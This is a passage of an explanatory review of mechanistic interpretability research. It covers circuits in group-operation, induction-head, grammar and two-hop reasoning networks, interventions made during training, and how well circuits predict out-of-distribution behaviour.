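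Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that these interventions can't establish the coset account. They repeated them on networks that add modulo 53, which can't use exact cosets because 53 is prime, and the results followed the same pattern. Reversing one sign reduced accuracy to zero, reversing both left it at 99.7 percent, and using the absolute value lowered the loss. The coset account had correctly predicted this pattern, but other accounts in which a neuron's two inputs cancel would predict it too.

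### One circuit that fits both accounts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the two proposed mechanisms inconsistent with each other. Wu and colleagues found that the team behind each mechanism was right about the individual neurons but had missed how they fit together.

In the triangle example, the matrices rotate and reflect the plane, which permutes the three corners. Each corner has a height along a chosen direction in the plane. A neuron's weight for a permutation is the height of the position where one particular corner ends up (for a, the permutation is run backwards). This height is a simple combination of the matrix's entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found. It is also the same for all permutations that take the corner to the same position, as Stander and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues prove that any weights with both properties have this form, with some finite set of points in place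 of the corners.

A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of corners, so nine for the triangle, and all of them use the same direction. The score of a candidate c then depends only on the permutation $\sigma = a^{-1}cb^{-1}$, which leaves every corner in place exactly when c is the right answer. If $h_i$ is the height of corner i, the score is, apart from a constant and an overall scale,

$$-\sum_i \max\big(0,\; h_i - h_{\sigma(i)}\big)$$

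The sum adds up how far the corners drop under σ. If the heights are 1, 0 and −1, the right answer scores 0, two wrong answers score −1 and the other three score −2. Any permutation that moves corners to different heights must lower at least one of them, because it can't raise them all. The right answer therefore scores highest for every pair of inputs. The formula explains how the neurons carry out the multiplication, which Chughtai and colleagues had not done.

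Wu and colleagues then used the account to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Their program builds an idealized network that follows the circuit exactly. Since the scores depend only on σ, a single run of this network gives the right answer's margin for all 14,400 pairs of permutations. The program then calculates a limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealized ones. The real network is certain to be right on every pair whose margin exceeds this limit. Checking the same condition for the Fourier circuit required going through the whole table.

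They tried this on 100 networks trained on the permutations of five objects. Brute force took an average of 2.20 seconds and found accuracies of nearly 100 percent. The new program took 0.75 seconds and proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks. A similar program based on the coset account alone proved nothing about any of the 100. The new program's speed advantage over brute force should grow with larger groups, because its work increases with the square of the number of permutations, while the work of brute force increases with the cube.

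The average proven accuracy was only 50.4 percent, because the new program also failed completely on many networks. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found 45 networks that didn't fit their account. Some had neurons that used different directions, and others lacked neurons for some pairs of points. The average for the other 55 was 91.7 percent. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams described, so checking for those properties wouldn't have revealed the gap in the new account, as the failed proofs did.

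A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one. The coset account leaves many weights unspecified, so the program had to use worst-case assumptions about them. Wu and colleagues concede that some of these assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary, and that turning an informal explanation into a proof always involves some judgement. Even a successful proof leaves open whether other descriptions also fit the network, the same problem that arose with the XOR circuits.

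According to Wu and colleagues, Yip and co-workers (2024) found that the neurons in a modular addition network together approximate an integral over phases, and used this to quickly calculate bounds on the network's error. Their formula has the same extra factor, depending on a − b, as the pizza algorithm.

### All inputs, but only one network

A compact proof covers pairs both inside and outside the training set. Uniform convergence bounds assume that the training examples are a random sample, but a compact proof would hold even if the sample were biased. However, it applies to only one network. For a network trained with a new seed, someone has to work out the new circuit and run the program again, and in the permutation experiments this failed about half the time.

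Like the formula for the Fourier circuit, the proof doesn't refer to the training set. It explains how the network computes its answers on all inputs, but not why training produced a network that works this way.

The failures also show that the complete circuit isn't necessary for generalization, since the 45 networks that lacked it were practically as accurate as the 55 that seemed to have it. As with the clock and the pizza, an explanation of why all 100 networks generalize has to be based on something they share, but the proof relies on a structure that only some of them have.

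The size of a circuit may help explain which solutions networks learn in training. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their seeds and counted which families of matrices they learned. The networks learned one family much more often than another, which was puzzling because both consist of 4 × 4 matrices. Wu and colleagues note that the smallest set of points that the matrices permute has five members for the common family and ten for the rare one. A complete circuit therefore needs at least 25 neurons for the common family and 100 for the rare one. Across all the families, the smaller the minimum circuit, the more often networks learned the family. Wu and colleagues found this pattern in existing results. A stronger test would be to train networks with different numbers of neurons and see whether larger networks learn the rare family more often.

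## Intervening on circuits while the network trains

In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Naomi Saphra argued that studying only the finished network can mislead researchers about what its parts do. Humans have a tailbone because their ancestors had tails, and much of their DNA has no visible effect on the body. Training may likewise leave a network with structures that have lost their function or never had one, and a researcher who finds one can easily invent a purpose for it.

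Ablation may not expose the mistake, because other parts may have learned to cancel a leftover structure's output, and removing the structure would leave their own output uncancelled. A part's role can also change during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed one language model through training and found that a set of components made its answers worse at first but better later.

Saphra recommends repeating any analysis on copies of the network saved during training, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. She adds that causal claims require interventions, and that some claims need no history at all, since people knew long before Darwin that eyes see. In 2025 she made a stronger claim in Quanta Magazine, that people who don't understand a model's origins don't understand why anything in it works. The Fourier circuit is a counterexample, because its formula explains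 the network's correct answers without reference to training. Her more moderate claim is more defensible, and it matters most for the training question.

### Induction heads

In several experiments, researchers have intervened on parts of a network during training, and many of these experiments concern induction heads. An attention head is one of several units that run in parallel in an attention stage, each taking information from selected positions in the input. An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the input. If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, the head finds the word that followed "Mrs" the first time and raises that word's logit. This also works for a name that never occurred in the training data.

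The circuit needs two layers. In the first, a previous-token head gives each position a record of the word before it, so the position of "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came before. In the second, the induction head at the new "Mrs" attends to the position with that record and copies its word, "Dursley", to the output.

The generalization at issue here is in-context learning, the ability to use new examples given in the prompt while the weights stay the same. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts, Olsson and co-workers found in 2022 that induction heads in language models form abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. In-context learning improves sharply in the same period.

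Olsson and co-workers tested whether forming induction heads caused this improvement by changing the architecture to make the heads easier to form. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise never do, and in deeper models the improvement came earlier in training.

### Supplying part of the circuit from the start

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened on individual steps of the circuit. Their network received two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. It had to give that character's label, so the answer to A 0 B 1 A was 0. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network couldn't memorize a label for each character. Training used 50 characters, five labels and 78,400 different sequences. The network had two layers of eight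 attention heads each and no neurons.

Early in training, the network learned only to pick one of the two labels in the prompt, so its accuracy was about 50 percent. Then the loss suddenly dropped, induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99 percent. The network also did well on 100 new characters and on pairs of labels that had never appeared together in training.

Having several second-layer heads speeds up training, even though the extra ones contribute little to the finished network. Removing the strongest head from the finished network lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one second-layer head switched on, each of the eight could learn the task alone, but more slowly.

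The main experiments used clamping, which replaces one computation with its ideal result from the first step of training while gradient descent trains everything else. The experimenters clamped activity instead of weights because networks with different random starts store the same information in different ways. A network given another network's trained first layer learned much faster if both had started from the same random weights.

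Singh and colleagues clamped different combinations of steps in a network with a single active second-layer head:

| Clamped from the start | Still to learn | How the loss falls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Suddenly, over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Suddenly, much as before |
| Whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | More sharply, over about 75,000 iterations |
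| Copying | First-layer step and matching | After a short plateau, over about 50,000 iterations |
| First-layer step and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |
| First-layer step and matching | Copying | Smoothly from the start |

From this they identified three subcircuits. The first records the previous token, the second matches the final character to its earlier appearance, and the third copies the label to the output. Earlier researchers had focused on the first two and often assumed copying was easy to learn.

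The subcircuits also helped explain why the drop came later with some kinds of data. Using more characters slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the sudden drop in the full network.

### How smooth learning can produce a sudden drop

Singh and colleagues explain the sudden drop with a toy model in which three lists of numbers, a, b and c, stand for the three subcircuits. Gradient descent adjusts all three to reduce the loss

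$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^{*}b_j^{*}c_k^{*}-a_ib_jc_k\right)^2$$

where the starred values are the targets. The lists are multiplied because the circuit works only if all its parts do.

The effect is easiest to see when each list contains a single number with a target of 1. The loss is then ½(1 − abc)², and a grows at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt}=(1-abc)\,bc$$

If b and c are both 0.01, this rate is only about 0.0001, because increasing a hardly helps while the other two are small. If all three numbers start at 0.01, their product takes about 95 units of time to reach 1 percent of its target, but fewer than four more to reach 50 percent. The loss therefore stays almost flat and then drops, even though each number grows smoothly throughout.

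Fixing c at 1 from the start cuts the time to reach 50 percent from about 99 units to 4.6. Fixing both b and c cuts it to 0.7 and removes the plateau. The transformer's loss curves changed similarly when more of the circuit was already in place.

The toy model also shows that progress measures can miss how components depend on one another during training. If a researcher sets b and c to their targets in versions of the model saved during an ordinary run, the loss still seems to drop suddenly, because a could not grow much during that run until b and c had grown too. Singh and colleagues saw the same thing in the transformer. When they gave each saved version perfect matching, the ability to copy seemed to appear suddenly, although a network that had perfect matching throughout training learned to copy smoothly.

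### Suppressing attention to grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) intervened on a larger model, BERT, which learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads come to specialize in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", for instance, one head may link "nests" to its adjective and another to its verb. This specialization forms abruptly between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, and the model's grammatical ability improves sharply soon afterwards.

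Across 25 BERT models trained with different random seeds, how closely attention followed grammar did not correlate with grammatical ability, which gave reason to doubt that this attention pattern matters. But all 25 models may have had enough of the pattern, in which case the remaining differences between them would be weak evidence about whether it matters.

Chen and colleagues changed the pattern directly by adding a term to the training loss. For every pair of grammatically linked words, the term takes the largest attention weight between them across all heads. A positive coefficient penalizes this attention, and a negative one rewards it. They tested grammar with pairs of sentences, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself", where the model should give the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 percent. These are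 averages over three runs:

| Attention to grammatical relations | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training impaired the model's grammar and raised its loss. Encouraging the pattern made the model worse at predicting words, with little or no benefit for grammar.

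Suppressing the pattern for 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps than leaving it alone, but the benefit was no longer statistically significant at 300,000 steps. Chen and colleagues had also chosen that duration because it gave the best result among those they tried. Longer suppression did lasting harm. At around step 6,000, the suppressed models began to develop another strategy, which seems to rely on more distant words. Once they had developed it, lifting the penalty no longer made grammatical attention form abruptly. Lifting the penalty while the models were changing strategy gave the worst results.

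### Do these experiments explain how the ability arises?

By Woodward's criterion, both studies give evidence about causes in the training process. The experimenters changed part of a network's internal activity during training, kept the data the same, and found that learning took a different course. Experiments on dataset size and weight decay also change the training process, but they can be designed without knowing the circuit, whereas clamping the matching step requires knowing that the step exists. Here the circuit is part of the etiological explanation, because the formation of one part affects how the others develop.

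The two studies explain different outcomes. Singh and colleagues show why in-context learning arrives late and suddenly, but not why the network learns a general method instead of memorizing its 78,400 training sequences. Explaining that would require an intervention that makes the network memorize. Chen and colleagues changed how well the model handled grammar by the end of training, but they don't explain why training normally produces the attention pattern or how the model uses that pattern to judge grammar.

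One objection is that fixing a component also changes what the rest of the network learns. This is partly what the experimenters want to measure. If copying develops sooner when matching already works, then matching influences the learning of copying. But a network with a fixed component may also find a different solution, in which case the experiment no longer shows how the ordinary circuit forms.

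Singh and colleagues clamped one second-layer head so that it always attended to the wrong label, but the network still learned the task smoothly by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one. In another run, they made all eight first-layer heads attend to the previous token. This severely slowed learning, probably because some of those heads normally help copy labels.

The main clamps aren't perfectly neutral either. The clamp that supplies the whole first-layer step also makes the task easier, because it keeps apart two signals that an ordinary network has to separate. The exact speed-ups in the table therefore don't reliably measure how much each part delays ordinary training. But the loss still dropped suddenly with this clamp in place, which is good evidence that matching and copying delay each other. The experiments with more characters and more labels also suggest that the clamped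 subcircuits behave much like those in the full network.

The objection is more serious for Chen and colleagues because their penalty acts on every head. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so the penalty may also discourage attention to nearby words in general, and the suppressed models did attend less to them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could affect some related factor, but they reply that grammatical ability always improved after the attention pattern formed, even when they shifted its timing. That makes coincidence unlikely, but the penalty could have delayed both the pattern and the ability through a third factor. A useful control would penalize attention between words that are equally close but not grammatically linked.

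### Newer experiments

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the hypothesis that the sudden formation of induction heads leads to a wide range of in-context learning abilities. They trained a billion-parameter language model but left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7 percent of the total. The model still read these tokens but got no training signal for predicting them.

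After 5,000 steps, this model continued a repeated random sequence only 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for an ordinary model. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5 percent, so having fewer tokens to learn from did not cause the loss of copying.

The model could still learn from examples when the answer was not there to copy. For instance, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", it should answer "Cairo". On 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5 percent and the ordinary model 20.6 percent. In some tasks, the right answer also appears among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, the model scored 22.1 percent and the ordinary model 15.1 percent. The ability also developed at about the same time in both models.

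So this kind of in-context learning does not depend on the sudden formation of many induction heads. It might still depend on a few, since one head still had a strong matching pattern, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. The main comparison used one run of each kind, but two further pairs of runs and a larger model gave similar results.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) also intervened through the data. They measured how a small language model's components respond to slight changes in its training data, then used these measurements to choose which tokens to weight more or less in training. Depending on the choice, the induction circuit formed earlier, later or not at all. Unlike clamping, which shows how one part of the circuit affects another, this experiment shows that the data can control the circuit's formation.

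Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) returned to handwritten characters in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, but kept each character's label fixed throughout training. In-context learning appeared and later gave way to a strategy that retrieves the final character's label, learned in training, and then looks for that label in the prompt. Both strategies used almost the same second layer, and the switch between them came from changes in the first layer.

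To test whether the later strategy had helped the earlier one, in-context learning, to form, researchers trained a new network on shuffled labels, so that only in-context learning would work. It learned very slowly. Another network learned quickly when its second layer and output weights were fixed at their values from the end of the first run. But the first run had gone through a period of in-context learning, which could have shaped those weights.

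They therefore repeated the experiment with second layers from a run in which in-context learning had never been useful. Only layers saved after about 10 to 32 million sequences still made in-context learning possible. So in-context learning can emerge partly because training is already building parts for the strategy that will replace it. Varma and colleagues' efficiency theory treats rival circuits as more or less separate, so it doesn't account for one helping another emerge.

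A toy model of two strategies with shared parts suggested that in-context learning would last if it could do the task as well as the other strategy. In the original data, the final image was usually a different drawing of the character in the prompt, which makes matching harder. When the experimenters used the identical drawing, in-context learning persisted, and it also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network.

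## Predicting behaviour outside the training distribution from circuits

The held-out pairs in modular addition come from the same table as the training pairs, whereas out-of-distribution inputs differ systematically from the training data. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested transformers on both kinds of input, using two tasks in which the answer depends on two facts. The networks generalized to both kinds of input on one task but failed on out-of-distribution inputs on the other, and their circuits suggest a reason for the difference.

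### Looking up one fact after another

In the first task, called composition, the network has to chain two facts. If Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. If $(h, r, t)$ stands for the fact that relation r leads from h to t, the rule is

$$(h, r_1, b)\ \text{and}\ (b, r_2, t)\ \Rightarrow\ (h, r_1, r_2, t)$$

The network reads h, r₁ and r₂ and has to give t immediately, without writing down the bridge b (Michelle, in the example).

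Wang and colleagues made up 2,000 entities with 20 random facts about each and reserved 5 percent of the facts. They trained the network on all 40,000 facts individually and on a large sample of the combinations of two unreserved facts, so it learned each reserved fact but never saw it in a combination. The ordinary test used new combinations of unreserved facts, and the out-of-distribution test used combinations of two reserved facts.

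An eight-layer transformer fitted its training set after about 14,000 steps. By then, its accuracy on the ordinary test had never exceeded 9.2 percent. It then grokked, and its accuracy on that test approached 100 percent after about 50 times as many steps. Its accuracy on the out-of-distribution test was still zero after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit in two ways. With the logit lens, they applied the network's final output step to the activity at an earlier layer to see which entity or relation that activity corresponded to. To test whether the network uses this information, they swapped in activity from a run with a different input and counted how often the answer changed.

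The circuit they found divides at layer 5. The lower layers look up the first fact and store the bridge at the position of r₁, and the upper layers then look up the second fact. Information in this kind of network only moves upwards through the layers, so once the network has found Michelle, it can't go back to the lower layers to look up when she was born. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of that fact.

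Training pushes the upper layers to store a copy of a fact only if that fact came second in some training combination, and no reserved fact did. Wang and colleagues found the bridge at layer 5 as usual when they examined the reserved combinations, so the failure seems to happen in the second lookup.

The bridge was also there before the network grokked, but swapping it then had little effect on the answer. The effect grew during grokking, which suggests that the network first memorized whole combinations and only later began to use the bridge.

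Wang and colleagues attribute this change to circuit efficiency, as Varma and colleagues did for modular addition. With 7.2 training combinations for every unreserved fact, a memorizing circuit must store about 274,000 combinations as well as the 40,000 single facts. The generalizing circuit needs to store at most two copies of the single facts, or 80,000 items. More combinations per fact should therefore favour the generalizing circuit, and they did make the network generalize sooner. At 18 combinations per fact, it reached 96.7 percent on the ordinary test before it had finished fitting the training set.

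Adding more entities while keeping this ratio fixed made no such difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the training data matters, not a critical dataset size. This corrects the idea of a critical size more than the efficiency theory behind it. Unlike in modular addition, the generalizing circuit also needs more capacity as the dataset grows, because it has to store every new fact.

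### Looking up both facts at once

In the second task, the network had to compare two entities on an attribute such as age, and work out whether the first was younger than, older than, or the same age as the second. There were 1,000 entities, each with a value for each of 20 attributes. Wang and colleagues reserved a tenth of these facts and again trained the network on them only individually, not in comparisons. After grokking, the network also compared entities correctly when both facts were reserved.

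In this circuit, the lower layers look up the two ages in parallel, each at the position of its own entity, and the upper layers compare them. Because neither lookup depends on the other, all the facts can be stored in the lower layers, and it doesn't matter whether training ever used a particular fact in a comparison.

The contrast between the two tasks supports the explanation, since the same type of network succeeded on the task where both lookups happen in the lower layers and failed on the task where one of them happens higher up. But Wang and colleagues already knew about the failure when they looked for its cause. Correct predictions of results that the explanation was not built to fit would be better evidence.

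### Making the layers share parameters

If the network fails because its upper layers lack their own copy of a fact, giving them access to the lower layers' copy should help. Wang and colleagues tested this by making the last four layers use the same parameters as the first four, so the input goes through the same four layers twice. The network then began to generalize to combinations of reserved facts, though much more slowly than to ordinary ones.

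The explanation also implies that a reserved fact should work in the first position but not in the second. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the composition task with an ordinary transformer and tested combinations of one reserved fact and one ordinary fact. When the first fact was reserved, the network generalized, although later than on ordinary combinations. When the second fact was reserved, accuracy stayed near chance throughout training.

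Sharing parameters halves the number of separate layers and can change how the network represents everything, so an improvement doesn't show that access to stored facts was the cause. Zhang and colleagues also tried a narrower intervention. They took a network that had finished ordinary training and trained only its upper layers on the reserved facts, supplying each fact's entity and relation as internal activity instead of input symbols. The network saw no new combinations during this stage, yet it became substantially better at combinations with a reserved fact in second position. This is stronger evidence that the fault was in the upper layers.

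Their results also explain why ordinary training on a single fact doesn't teach the upper layers to look it up. The network has already found the answer by layer 5, so the remaining layers only have to pass it on. For single facts, Zhang and colleagues could predict the final layer's activity almost perfectly from layer 5 with a linear formula. The formula worked less well for combinations, as one would expect if the upper layers still had to look something up.

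Sharing parameters doesn't fully solve the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' main setup, a network with shared layers got 97 percent of combinations right when only the second fact was reserved and 84 percent when both were. On questions in ordinary English, the scores were 79 and 66 percent. *DiscoLoop* (2026) likewise reports that a network that reuses its layers starts to generalize on such a task but remains far from perfect, especially out of distribution.

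One reason may be that a network can reuse a stored fact only if it represents the bridge similarly in both roles. Michelle is an input in the lower layers but an intermediate result in the second lookup, and the activity representing her may differ. Zhang and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the two kinds of activity was about 0 in an ordinary network and 0.81 in one with shared layers.

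### Does the circuit work for new facts?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, tested whether a network that has formed this circuit can use it on facts it learns later. They trained transformers with shared layers on the composition task until the models grokked, then trained them further on 2,000 new facts. They mixed in 8,000 old facts and combinations of old facts to prevent forgetting, but no combinations containing a new fact.

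A network that had learned the general rule should have been able to use a new fact in either position. This network could often find the bridge and complete the second step at once when the new fact came first, but when the new fact came second, it found the bridge and failed to give the answer. To use new facts in the second position, it needed another long period of training or many more examples, including combinations of the new facts.

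If separate stores had been the only obstacle, the network should have succeeded in both positions, because the shared layers had learned the new facts. It probably failed because it had learned to retrieve each new fact when the entity was an input, but not when the entity was an intermediate result. He and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the differences in activity that Zhang and colleagues measured.

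He and colleagues also varied the first stage of training. When they added combinations with the reserved facts in both positions, the network needed about 300,000 steps, compared with about a million for natural grokking. Using the logit lens, they found the correct bridge behind every correct answer, and the network later handled new facts as well as one that had grokked naturally. They conclude that the long training gradually brings more facts into a circuit that the network already uses for others, rather than producing a new way of reasoning.

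In another version, the added combinations had the reserved facts only in second position. Test accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the logit lens did not detect the bridge in the middle layers. These "fake grokked" networks later memorized new facts but failed to combine them with old ones. The logit lens therefore revealed a difference that test accuracy did not show and that mattered for what the networks could learn next. The bridge may not have been entirely absent, though, because the logit lens can miss information stored in an unusual form.

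### Predicting which rule a network will follow

In these experiments, researchers looked for a circuit to explain a success or failure they had already seen. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what networks would do on a new kind of input using only their activity on the familiar kind.

One study trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were properly nested. Half of the training strings were, such as (()()), and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify the training strings correctly just by checking that the numbers were equal, or by also checking that closing brackets never outnumbered opening ones when reading from the left. The two rules disagree on the string `)(`, which has equal numbers but starts with a bracket that closes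 nothing. The out-of-distribution test used 1,000 strings of this kind, and a network's score was the share it rejected, since the nesting rule rejects them all.

Li and colleagues trained networks with one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three settings of weight decay. They trained 15 networks for each combination, varying the random starting weights and the order of the data. All of them reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings. On the new strings, 66 networks accepted every string, as counting requires, and 28 scored at least 90 percent for nesting.

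Another 18 networks followed a rule the researchers had not planned for: they accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. This rule would fail on half of the training strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so these networks used it only on the new strings. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect the rule was left over from earlier in training.

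To predict which networks would follow the nesting rule, Li and colleagues looked at where attention heads attended from the end of the string. A position is a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. Heads they call violation-detecting attended more to violations than to any other position. Heads they call sign-matching did so only if the string also ended in a violation, and otherwise attended to the positions without one. They call both types hierarchical. A head qualified if it separated violations from other positions on at least 80 percent of the relevant strings.

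Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those that had a hierarchical head on familiar strings mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. Of the networks that mostly followed the rule on new strings, 68 percent had such a head. None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head or learned nesting.

Li and colleagues also tested how often a predictor ranked a nesting network above a non-nesting one, using held-out networks. Guessing would score 0.5. A predictor based on the presence of a hierarchical head scored 0.85, but one based only on training settings, such as depth and weight decay, scored 0.95. The head-based predictor did better only for combinations of depth and weight decay that were absent from the data used to fit the predictors, scoring 0.73 against 0.54. Examining a network's circuits is therefore most useful when there is no record of how similar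 networks turned out.

The second task was to turn English statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the question begins with "does", which is both the first auxiliary verb and the auxiliary of the main clause. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main clause's auxiliary is "does", so the word a network moves to the front shows which of the two it picks. Li and colleagues studied 79 six-layer language models that differed in little besides their random seeds.

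Of the 79 models, 59 had an attention head that regularly put more than a fifth of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in familiar sentences. Of those 59, 76 percent mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, and the head was present in 85 percent of all the models that followed the rule. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed it. Using the head to predict which models would follow the rule would have been right 72 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 67 percent from predicting that every model would follow it.

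### A good sign that isn't a cause

Li and colleagues then tested whether the bracket networks used their hierarchical heads to apply the nesting rule. They made every head attend equally to all earlier positions and measured the change on the new strings. Networks with violation-detecting heads became worse at applying the rule, as expected if the heads helped, but networks with sign-matching heads became better. The presence of a sign-matching head predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule, yet the head seemed to make the network follow it less. Changing one head at a time gave the same pattern, with smaller effects.

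The reversal is real, in that sign-matching heads on the new strings did correlate with nesting, but a researcher who had only familiar strings could not have identified those heads reliably. The predictions classify heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, while the ablation results classify them by their behaviour on new ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to violations on the new ones. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to make both types of network worse at nesting.

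In the English task, ablating the heads changed the average out-of-distribution score by less than one percentage point. The heads weakly predicted the rule, but the models didn't seem to depend on them. Li and colleagues describe the reversal in the bracket task as a "proof of existence", not a general result.

A feature that reliably correlates with a behaviour can predict it without being a cause in Woodward's sense. Li and colleagues compare their method to genetic studies that link red hair to a person's response to painkillers. Doctors can use this correlation, even though dyeing someone's hair wouldn't change how much painkiller they need. Sign-matching heads may likewise be a side effect of learning to nest. Li and colleagues also consider that the heads may malfunction on new strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from earlier in training, because weight decay makes them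 more common.

Li and colleagues defend the method on instrumentalist grounds. In the philosophy of science, realists think a good theory describes things that exist, such as quarks, while instrumentalists think a theory only needs to predict what people will observe. For Li and colleagues' purpose, it is enough that treating a network as though it represented nesting lets them predict its answers, whether or not the heads carry out the rule.

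They also argue that ablation is less reliable than researchers often assume. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, but it had large effects on new strings. The two effects correlated at 0.24 across networks. A researcher who ablated a head using only familiar strings could easily conclude that it did nothing.

This defence works for someone choosing the finished network most likely to check nesting, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to change what a network does. Strengthening sign-matching heads to make a network check nesting would probably have the opposite effect. The correlation could also disappear if the networks were trained differently, and nobody could predict when without knowing what produces it. By contrast, the account of the two-fact circuit showed what to change and which position would cause trouble.

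The researchers also used the method to choose between rules they already had in mind. The absence of a hierarchical head suggests that a network won't check nesting, but it doesn't show whether the network will count brackets or check only the first one.

Knowing which internal activity causes a model's answers can improve predictions of its behaviour. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly after they altered its inputs, for example by replacing dollar signs with lira signs in a question about prices. They used internal activity that interventions had linked to the model's answers. For each altered input, they copied this activity into several inputs that the model had answered correctly and checked whether the answer to the altered input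 carried over. If it did, they took this as evidence that the model was still using its usual method and that its answer was probably correct.

Across five tasks, this method scored on average 13.84 percent higher than earlier methods, on the same kind of ranking measure that Li and colleagues used. This result doesn't contradict the bracket results, because Huang and colleagues examined the model while it processed each unfamiliar input, whereas Li and colleagues had to make their prediction from familiar inputs alone.

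### A circuit on prompts its algorithm can't handle

Researchers often describe a circuit by a simple algorithm, which gives a prediction of what the model will do with new inputs. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested such predictions in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Kevin Wang and co-workers had found the circuit using prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

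The supposed algorithm finds the names in the prompt, discards any name that occurs more than once, and outputs the one that remains. In the circuit, some attention heads detect the repeated name, others suppress attention to it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

Nainani and colleagues added the words "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink. Both names now occur twice, so the algorithm has nothing left to output. In another version, Mary occurs three times and John twice. If the circuit suppressed the most frequent name, it would answer "John". They ran the whole model and the isolated circuit on 200 prompts of each kind and measured the average logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one:

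| Prompt | Whole model | Original circuit alone | Extended circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only John repeated | 3.48 | 3.12 | same circuit |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The algorithm should have failed on the new prompts, but the model still preferred the right name. A logit difference of 2.12 makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John". More surprisingly, the original circuit did better alone than the whole model did.

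Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers isolate a circuit, by overwriting everything outside it with average values. In the original prompts, only John is repeated, so only the second "John" has an important path to the heads that detect repetition. The isolated circuit keeps this path but loses the matching path from the second "Mary", so it always suppresses John, which happens to be correct in all of these prompts. The whole model has both paths, and one of the heads involved in suppression splits its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

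Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuits that the model uses on the new prompts. Both circuits contained all 26 components and all 110 connections of the original, plus 10 or 20 connections from the additional mentions of Mary. They conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. That is a fair description of its components, but the algorithm wrongly predicted that the model would fail, and the isolated circuit suggested that the model would do much better than it did.

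It is still not entirely clear how the model chooses between two repeated names. The model does better when Mary comes first, and one head attends mainly to whichever name came first. In the table, the extended circuits reproduce only 77 or 79 percent of the model's preference for the right name.

The connections from the second "Mary" were missing from the original circuit because the original prompts had no second "Mary". An ablation shows what a part does only on the inputs tested, so a part that makes no difference on those inputs may matter on others. Researchers can test every pair of numbers in modular addition, but there are too many possible English prompts to test them all.

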